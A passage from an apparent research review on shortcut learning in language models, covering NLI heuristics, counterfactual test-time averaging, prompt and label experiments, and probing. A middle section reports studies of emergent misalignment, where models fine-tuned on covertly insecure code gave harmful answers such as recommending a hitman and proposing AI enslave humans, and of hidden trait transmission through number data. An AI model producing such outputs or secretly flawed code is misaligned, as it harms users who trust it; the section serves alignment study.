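GPT-4 never made BERT's best-known error, which is to accept a hypothesis that swaps the premise's subject and object. It still accepted about a quarter of the misleading hypotheses that were subsequences of the premise. LLaMA2-Chat-13B accepted almost any hypothesis that appeared word for word in the premise. Mistral-7B's high scores on misleading pairs are less impressive because it also rejected about half of the hypotheses that did follow from the premise.

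These scores are weak evidence about what models learn from fine-tuning, since Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models. HANS had also been public for five years, so some of its sentences may have been in the models' pre-training data.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a benchmark meant to use sentences that a model is unlikely to have seen. Its 360 sentences contain from one nested clause ("The cat that the dog chased meowed") to six. Half describe plausible events. The other half have the same grammar but give each noun verbs that suit a different noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that works out who did what from the grammar should do equally well on both halves, while one that relies on what usually happens should do worse on the implausible half.

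Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, showed this clearly on the easy questions, such as what a character did or who did something to it.

| Nested clauses | Reasoning first? | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Six | No | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Six | Yes | 94.6% | 91.9% |

With six clauses, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 38 points when the model answered directly and under 3 points when it reasoned first. On harder questions about the structure of the six-clause sentences, a gap remained even with reasoning, and Claude scored 84.1% on plausible sentences and 71.0% on implausible ones. In one case, reasoning led Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose "cycled around" as the verb for a bicycle because it made more sense, although the sentence's grammar required "orbited".

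Part of the gap may come from wording rather than plausibility, because the two halves of CenterBench use different nouns and verbs, and the implausible half is full of rare phrases such as "trumpeted at". On questions about the consequences of a character's involvement, models that answered directly did slightly better on implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%), perhaps because familiar events suggested a familiar but wrong outcome. Madhusudan and colleagues report that plausibility had no such consistent effect on people, but they tested people on only eight sentences, with three people per sentence.

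A 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large models, along with fine-tuned ones like BERT, on NLI pairs with every noun deleted. On MNLI, systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their lead over guessing. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, these systems kept 14–29%. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3, an open model, kept 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

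Memorisation could explain this, since MNLI is old and widely available online. If so, deletion should reduce accuracy less on pairs whose text appears in a model's pre-training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could test this on OLMo, because its developers publish its pre-training data, and they found no link. The source passages of ANLI were in fact far more common in that data than those of MNLI.

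Cues in the hypothesis explained more. The two researchers trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, which scored 54.3% on MNLI, about what Gururangan and colleagues had found eight years earlier. The researchers counted the pairs it got right as having a usable cue and compared them with the rest. When they hid the premise, OLMo 3 32B lost 18 points less on the pairs with a cue. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", it lost more on these pairs than on the rest. This pattern was clear in the open models that did best without nouns, but mostly absent from the models they could reach only through a company's servers, such as GPT-4o.

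To rule out memorisation altogether, a further test used 368 new pairs built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested instead kept more of it on the cue-free pairs. The exact sizes are uncertain because the cue-free hypotheses were longer and usually only one volunteer had checked each pair, but this reversal is hard to explain without the cues.

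With nothing deleted, every model scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free pairs. So these models can judge ordinary entailment without a known cue, which is a real change from BERT. But they still use cues when cues are available, and benchmarks still reward this. The study did not rerun HANS or the contrast sets, and it included no models from Anthropic or Google and none from OpenAI newer than GPT-4o. GPT-4's trouble with subsequences may or may not persist in its successors.

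Of the eight models, only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and only Grok 4.7 kept about as much of its lead on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Together with Claude's results on nested clauses, this suggests that reasoning reduces reliance on surface cues, but the Grok result comes from one model tested on 400 pairs per task.

### Is the edit to blame?

GPT-4 scored 85.6% on Yuan and colleagues' MNLI sample, but 54.3% after they added phrases like "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. Delbari and Pilehvar's results for smaller models are a reason not to assume that the word "not" caused the drop, even though negation is a known cue for contradiction. They used two versions of the test, which add "and false is not true" and "and true is true", so only the first adds the word "not".

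| Model | Unedited MNLI | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.1% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| BERT | 84.3% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa | 87.5% | 63.0% | 57.1% |

BERT lost 28 points with the negated phrase and 25 with the phrase that contains no negation, so most of the drop came from adding a pointless clause of any kind. Without the middle column, the whole drop would appear to come from a negation shortcut.

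In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that this problem affects much of the research on altered prompts. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

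Their remedy is to compare each edit with an irrelevant one of the same size. For prompt $i$, let $d_i^{\text{edit}}$ be the distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit of interest, and $d_i^{\text{para}}$ the same distance for a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. The quantity to test is

$$\Delta_i = d_i^{\text{edit}} - d_i^{\text{para}}$$

The edit matters more than rewording only if the average difference between their effects is clearly above zero. The edit and the paraphrases need to alter similar amounts of text, because on one triage question the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%.

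Yang and colleagues applied this method to an earlier study that found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 tests, only five remained significant, all for an exaggerated writing style and all in the smaller of two Llama models. The method can still detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the small model and 96% for the large one, while paraphrasing changed almost no answers.

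A null result here does not prove that a model ignores gender. The triage tests used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase that slightly alters the meaning makes the baseline too strict. Counting changed answers can also miss small shifts in a consistent direction. In a separate experiment on short biographies, changing the subject from a man to a woman rarely flipped Qwen3-32B's choice between "professor" and "nurse", but it lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average, which is a clear bias.

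Altered inputs can also distort scores by tipping a model towards one answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs. Based on its raw answers, it kept 22% of its original lead over guessing. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its general preference for that label, the figure was 49%.

The scoring script can also distort results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They prompted the models to name their chosen option on a final line, but their script searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model chose B and then explained what was wrong with C and D, the script recorded D. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points over the more verbose original. The gain disappeared when the script checked the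 requested line first. Any edit that makes a model explain its answers more or less could produce a similar false result in a shortcut test.

Small differences between training methods can be due to chance. In the same study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of nearly every change they made to their data or training method.

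### Averaging over edited inputs

Edits can also be a remedy. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, start from a model that already has a shortcut and leave its weights alone. For each input, a second model writes one version for every value of the shortcut, such as a male and a female version of the same biography. The final prediction is a weighted average of the first model's predictions:

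$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the input edited to have shortcut value $s$, $M(x_s)$ is the model's probability for the label, and the weights $w_s(x)$ add up to 1. Every biography gets both a male and a female version, so the original gender no longer affects the result if the weights don't depend on it.

Suppose a model has to tell attorneys from paralegals, and in its training data 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals are men. One biography describes a woman whose work alone would make "attorney" 90% likely. Another describes a man whose work alone would make it 30% likely. A model that has learned the training data's probabilities exactly gives "attorney" a probability of 32% for the woman and 89% for the man, even though her work fits the label better. Averaging each probability equally with the one the model would give if the person's gender were swapped yields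 66% for the woman and 46% for the man.

The order is now right. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an average with any fixed weights ranks inputs exactly as the best possible predictor without the shortcut would. Both probabilities are still too close to 50%. To correct them, each version needs a weight equal to how often its shortcut value occurs in training among texts with the same relevant content. For the woman's biography, the weights are 0.86 for the male version and 0.14 for the female one, which gives exactly 90%.

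The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- Somebody has already identified the shortcut and all its values.
- The editor changes the shortcut and nothing else that matters.
- Among texts with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the content.
- The model has learned the true probabilities in its training data.
- New data differ from the training data only in how the shortcut goes with the label.

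The ideal weights depend on the training data, which a user normally can't see. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. To do this, they must further assume that those probabilities match the training data too.

They tested the method on six open models. They fine-tuned the models on data in which a planted cue matched the label in about 95% of cases, then reversed the cue at test time. One task was to choose between attorney and paralegal, and the other was to judge whether a mathematical solution was correct. In the second task, the cue was a user's remark such as "I think this solution is correct". Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column is for models trained on balanced data, in which the cue was equally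 common with both labels.

| Task and training | No averaging | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole text | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Maths, labels only | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Occupation, labels only | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Models without fine-tuning also tended to follow the user's remark. They scored 0.11 on the same maths test, and averaging with equal weights raised their score to 0.61.

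Estimated weights worked best when fine-tuning had covered the whole text. When it had covered only the labels, it had not trained the model to estimate how likely each version of the text was, and equal weights did better on both tasks. Matton and colleagues offer a procedure that checks unlabelled data for signs of this problem and chooses between estimated and equal weights. It usually picks the better option.

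Other failures are harder to avoid. A user can't average over a shortcut that nobody has noticed, and some cues are difficult to edit without changing the correct answer. Changing a pronoun leaves a biography's account of the job intact, but changing how many words two sentences share can easily change whether one follows from the other. Averaging also recovers only what the model has learned besides the shortcut. If a model had learned to use only gender, every biography would get the same average. In the maths task with training on labels only, averaging reached 0.68, while models trained on the balanced data reached 0.79. One likely reason is that the shortcut made it less necessary for the model to learn how to check the solutions.

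## Altered instructions and training examples

Developers tell a model what a task is through instructions and examples. If the model uses their content, replacing them with irrelevant or wrong ones should change its answers. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 found that such replacements often made surprisingly little difference. Later experiments tested fine-tuned models outside the task they were trained on, and found that fine-tuning can teach a model a general idea that no single example states.

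### Instructions that made little difference

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI, each with different text around the premise and hypothesis. A correct template used wording such as "Are we justified in saying that", and the model had to answer "yes" or "no". They fine-tuned models on 4 to 256 labelled pairs in one template and tested them on new pairs in the same template. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they put 16 labelled pairs in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The table shows how many of the eight models did significantly better with correct instructions than with each alternative.

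| Alternative | Example | Models that did better with correct instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading, related task | "Can that be paraphrased as" | 4 |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" | 3 |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long | 0 |
| No added text | Premise, then hypothesis | 7 |

No model learned measurably faster with a proper question than with a remark about soup stock. Nearly all of them did worse without the added text, so they did not ignore it altogether.

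The labelled pairs may explain part of this, because they already show what the task is. A model trained on 32 of them can find the right answers under almost any template, and a person who noticed that the labels contradicted the instructions might also go by the labels. But T0++ gave a similar result without any examples. It is a version of T5 fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, though not on NLI, and it scored 78% both with a correct question and with "Is that grammatically correct?" If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences are grammatical. T0++ may treat two passages followed by any yes/no question as an entailment task. Still, it was the only model whose scores without examples differed significantly between correct instructions and every other kind of template.

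The answer words mattered much more than the question. With 32 labelled pairs, ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, scored 22 points lower when it had to answer "no" if the hypothesis followed and "yes" if it didn't. A smaller T0 model learned faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a correct question with the answers "cat" and "dog". So these models responded to the meaning of some words, but a familiar answer format affected them more than the meaning of the instruction did.

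Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each with a written definition and usually a few examples, so that the model can carry out new tasks from their definitions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much of the benefit depends on what the definitions mean. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on a large collection of tasks and tested it on 119 others. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of the possible labels and removed the definitions of free-text tasks entirely. The model did almost as well as with the original definitions.

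Much of the gain from instruction tuning came from learning the answer format. Before tuning, the model produced an allowed label on 27% of the classification items and got about 13% of the items right. After training on one instance of each task, it produced an allowed label on 97% and got 43% right, about the same as choosing an allowed label at random (42.6%). With 200 instances per task, it got 52% right, so it eventually learned more than the format.

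Kung and Peng used the same kind of definition in training and testing, so a model trained on simplified definitions was never given fuller ones. Their result shows that full definitions added little to the score, but not that a model trained on full definitions ignores them. The content mattered more for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on more varied instructions. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions only at test time, Alpaca lost 3.4 points on classification tasks and 9.6 on free-text tasks. The free-text tasks were scored with Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

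Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, used the same task collection to test definitions in finer detail. After training models on full definitions, they removed phrases one at a time, keeping each cut that did not lower the score. For T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, the search kept only 41% of the words and word pieces, and Rouge-L on other examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. Many of the shortened definitions were ungrammatical fragments. However, the search used correct answers to decide what to cut, which also tuned each definition to its task, so the higher score doesn't prove that the missing words had no effect.

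In a separate experiment, they labelled each sentence of every definition by its function, removed one kind throughout and retrained the models. These are the Rouge-L scores for T5-XL:

| Definition in training and testing | Classification | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without information about the labels | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Same words in random order | 64.1 | 37.3 |
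| Task category, domain and labels only | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| None | 55.6 | 36.0 |

Information about labels contributed most to performance, and for classification a short form with a few standard fields worked at least as well as a full definition. The models also used information about what the labels meant. When a test task used labels that had also appeared in training tasks, the models did not need a list of the labels, but removing the explanation of each label lowered scores by an average of 13 points across those tasks. "Yes" can mean different things in different tasks, and the models used the definition to tell which meaning applied. When Yin and colleagues cut secondary details, the two smaller models scored no worse, but T5-XL lost about 1.5 points, so larger models may make more use of the rest of the definition.

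### Examples with wrong labels

Large models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in such examples with random ones. They tested six models, each with two ways of scoring the possible answers, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

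Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered several models' scores by 3–16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points with the usual scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly show a model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format an answer. On this view, the model already has the rule that connects a review to "positive" or "negative", and the examples only prompt the model to use it.

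Random labels can't establish that a model ignores labels, however, because they don't support any other rule. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "positive" has its normal meaning rather than the reverse, and each example shifts these odds by a factor of 1.5 towards whichever meaning its label supports. Sixteen random labels split roughly evenly, so their effects mostly cancel and the model's answers barely change, even though it uses every label. Sixteen reversed labels divide the odds by $1.5^{16}$, or about 657, which puts the reversed meaning ahead by more than 6 to 1.

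Wei and colleagues (2023) ran the more informative test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed the examples' labels but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. With 16 examples per label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, which agrees with the earlier experiments. Min and colleagues had also tried labels that were always wrong, but reported results for only two fairly small models, one of which lost nearly 10 points on classification.

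A second test by Wei and colleagues used the labels "foo" and "bar", which mean nothing for the task, so a model could succeed only by learning from the examples. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On NLI with eight examples per label, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Size cannot fully explain the results, because the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance with reversed labels. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar", but it also made the model rely more on what labels normally mean, since the tuned versions never scored below chance with reversed labels.

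*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), a later study of the open LLaMA and Falcon models, also found that reversed labels usually made predictions significantly worse on tasks the models could do at all. Together, these results support a narrower reading than the earlier one. A model may answer from prior knowledge when the examples are uninformative, but still follow the examples when they consistently indicate a different answer.

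A model can also pick up a shortcut from the examples in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a cue, either a common word or a neutral sentence, to all the examples with one label, then to test items with the other label. On film reviews, GPT-2 Large's accuracy fell from 63% to 22%. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the sentence. Adding the cue to the examples alone changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, so the cue hadn't just made the text harder to read. Accuracy fell even when the cue appeared in only one of eight examples.

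Tang and colleagues report that larger models relied on the cue more. That holds for most of their comparisons, partly because the smallest model was already guessing and had little accuracy to lose. But on product reviews, the planted sentence lowered the largest OPT model's accuracy by 35 points and that of the three smaller ones by 49 to 59.

### Stating a rule that no example states

Fine-tuning offers a stricter test of whether a model has learned what its examples have in common. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name. A typical training example gave a function's name and an input, and the answer was the output. About half of the 96,000 examples were of this kind, and the rest combined some of the functions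 with each other or with added constants.

The inputs ranged only from −99 to 98, so each one appeared about 13 times per function in training. The model could have memorised the outputs, so its accuracy on these inputs couldn't show whether it had found the rule. Treutlein and colleagues therefore asked it to write each function's definition in Python, which training had never required. It could do this for most of the simple functions, but struggled when a function both multiplied and added. It could also work backwards from output to input. To check that it wasn't just producing likely-looking definitions, they compared how often it gave the same definition for the right function name and for other names.

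In another task, the model was trained only on the distances and directions between known cities and "City 50337", which was really Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. Across ten training runs with five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time. When it had to pick a typical local food over foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one a probability of 57%. In a third task, each training example showed a single flip of a biased coin. Treutlein and colleagues then used the probabilities each model gave to possible biases to tell whether its training coin had landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so memorising a few examples could not have been enough.

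GPT-3.5 did much worse with the same kinds of examples in its prompt, which suggests that it had inferred the hidden facts during fine-tuning rather than by recalling examples when asked. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with the finding that fine-tuned models can describe the behaviour they are learning. In both cases a model describes a pattern that its training examples illustrate but don't state.

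The rival explanation is that the model learned no new concept, and fine-tuning only connected a new name to something it had already learned in pre-training, such as Paris, addition or a Python function. Treutlein and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by using constants of up to 1,000, because functions like $x + 883$ are much rarer in pre-training data than those with small constants. The model still did well, so it is unlikely that it had only matched its examples to a function it had often seen before, although addition itself was still familiar.

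Results were weaker when there was no name to attach a concept to. In one experiment, each prompt used one of two hidden functions without naming it. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the two functions, although it did better than a baseline. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a model can learn through fine-tuning which existing concept fits thousands of separate examples, and then use that concept in new kinds of questions. It provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning can create an entirely new concept.

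### Narrow training with broad effects

In those experiments, the model inferred the concept the researchers had in mind, but this need not happen. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The answers were only code, with no mention of the flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and proposed that AI should enslave humans.

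On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, or hostile or harmful in ways its developers did not want. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These questions invite extreme answers, so the rates would probably be much lower in ordinary conversation. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

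In Betley and colleagues' controls, the effect did not appear with secure code in the same format, or with the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The insecure code was identical with and without the request, so its wording can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, since a programmer who secretly gives someone flawed code means harm, unlike one who supplies it on request.

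Researchers later found the effect with other training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model that had been told to be "evil and misaligned". They left those instructions out of the training data, which contained many numbers like 666 and 911. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

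The model may not have understood what those numbers stand for. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment with a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers had this copy generate number sequences, then removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, so a broad change in behaviour isn't proof that a model inferred a concept from what its examples mean to people.

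Researchers still disagree about how general the learned concept is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea that these models switch to an evil persona. They fine-tuned open models in 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, then gave them 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average activations for the training prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when a prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model instructed to act as an evil persona showed no such trend.

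The format of the examples also mattered. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as bad medical advice as Python functions, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect at test time, when models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers if they had to answer in a Python template. Format should have less effect on a model that had learned only "be malicious". The correlation probably overstates how consistent the pattern is, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model. But their results are consistent with the model learning something broader than insecure code and applying it more strongly to prompts that resemble its training data.

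Pre-training probably supplied much of the broader concept. Betley and colleagues found misalignment even when they fine-tuned a version of Qwen that had gone through pre-training but no safety or chat training, so those later stages can't be the only source. They advise caution about the exact rates because misaligned answers were hard to separate from insecure code in that experiment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both findings are consistent with fine-tuning mostly reusing existing mechanisms. If so, the training examples determine which existing concept a model uses, and a small change in their context could lead it to use a different one.

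### The same examples under different prompts

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this by changing only the prompt that accompanied the training data. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used Spanish and capital letters on unrelated questions too. They repeated the training with a line added to the system prompt, the text that sets out how a model should behave, and removed that line for testing. They did the same with insecure code in a second set of experiments.

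| Training answers | Line in the training prompt | Behaviour afterwards, without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish in capitals | None | Spanish in capitals |
| Spanish in capitals | "You always speak in Spanish." | English, often in capitals |
| Spanish in capitals | "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish without capitals |
| Insecure code | None | Insecure code, broad misalignment |
| Insecure code | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Insecure code, little broad misalignment |
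| Insecure code | A similar description of a coding assistant, without the flaws | Broad misalignment remains |

Oddly, telling a model to speak Spanish during training stopped it from learning to speak Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues explain this through the size of the weight changes. In a simplified case, suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z is a single number in the model. Training to minimise $-\log p$ changes $z$ by an amount proportional to $1 - p$. When the model would answer in Spanish only 1% of the time, $1 - p$ is 0.99. When an instruction already makes Spanish 95% likely, it is 0.05, so the change is about a twentieth as large. Capital letters are still unlikely, so training continues to teach the model to use them.

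The content of the added line mattered in Tan and colleagues' study, unlike the content of Webson and Pavlick's templates. A line describing the subtle errors in the code prevented broad misalignment, but a line of similar length and style that left them out did not. One reason for the difference may be what the two studies measured. Webson and Pavlick kept the same template in training and testing and scored the task itself, which the labels were enough to teach. Tan and colleagues removed the line and tested other tasks, where different lessons from the same examples would lead to different behaviour. In the study of feature strength, prompts that named a feature also changed which feature the classifiers followed.

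Tan and colleagues also tested whether such a line has to draw on knowledge from pre-training. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." In a second round of training, on Spanish answers in capitals, "You are Bob." worked about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish, but "You are Alice." had a weaker effect than an explicit mention of capitals. So a model can learn the link between a prompt and a behaviour from fine-tuning, though not reliably. In this experiment, the model could already produce both behaviours.

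The method has limits. A model trained with the "malicious" line still occasionally gives a misaligned answer, and some other prompts bring the behaviour back. In GPT-4.1, the line about Spanish also made the model write in capitals less often, and it remains unclear why. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

### Why a general concept can be the wrong one

A model trained on the insecure-code examples could learn to write insecure code whenever someone asks for code, to harm users without telling them, or to act as a malicious assistant in every way. All three rules produce the same flawed answers to coding requests, so testing the model on more coding requests can't show which one it learned. The second and third rules are more abstract than word overlap, and a model needs some grasp of meaning to follow them. But a developer who wanted only insecure code, perhaps to test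 a security tool, would no more have intended these rules than a shortcut based on the word "not".

Even harmless examples can teach a model an unintended concept. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The line about being a malicious assistant reduced the misalignment here too, although nothing in the examples was malicious. The models seem to have connected unpopular tastes with a wider set of undesirable traits.

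Which concept a model learns also depends on the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to give archaic names when asked for a bird species. GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B. The paper's own version of the experiment includes comparison data with the modern names of the same birds, which separates the effect of archaic names from the effect of answering questions about birds.

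A model that has found the intended concept also does not always apply it. Treutlein and colleagues' models could often identify City 50337 as Paris, and their estimates of its distance from faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. Yet they did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden city, probably because they had never been trained on such short distances. Anyone who knows that the city is Paris, and roughly where Paris is, should find short distances no harder to estimate than long ones.

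Adding examples that contradict the unwanted rule can help, as it does with simpler cues. Betley and colleagues describe a follow-up in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a small number of harmless examples also reduced the misalignment considerably, even when those examples came from a different field.

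## Probes and interventions inside the model

A model's answers are often consistent with several rules, as they were after training on insecure code. Researchers can narrow down which rule the model learned by using probes and causal interventions to examine the activations that produce its answers.

### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers run labelled sentences through a model, keep its weights fixed and record the activation vector $h$ for each word or sentence at one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict a property from this vector alone. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the probe computes

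$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of "plural". Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the number $b$. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the vectors probably contain information about number. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, because moving $h$ along $w$ raises $p$ faster than moving it any other way.

High probe accuracy can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels and use the vectors only to identify each word. Or the vectors may contain information that the model doesn't use.

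Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned anything about these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

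| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe reached 96.3% on vectors from a randomly weighted network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input, so most of the accuracy required no learned knowledge of how words combine.

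*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control tasks are best solved by pure memorisation. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere. Selectivity is useful for choosing a probe that can't memorise much, but it doesn't measure how much grammar a model has learned.

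### From finding information to showing its use

Even a well-designed probe can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 open models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. They also tested how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Across the models, probe accuracy did not significantly predict the overall test score. For some of the hardest sentences, they also checked whether the probe had found the relevant connection, such as the one between a verb and its subject. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40–60% of cases.

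Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They erased a property from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. To do this, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained and continued until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common label. Deleting one direction means replacing each vector $h$ with

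$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Any deletion does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after erasing it | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
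| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

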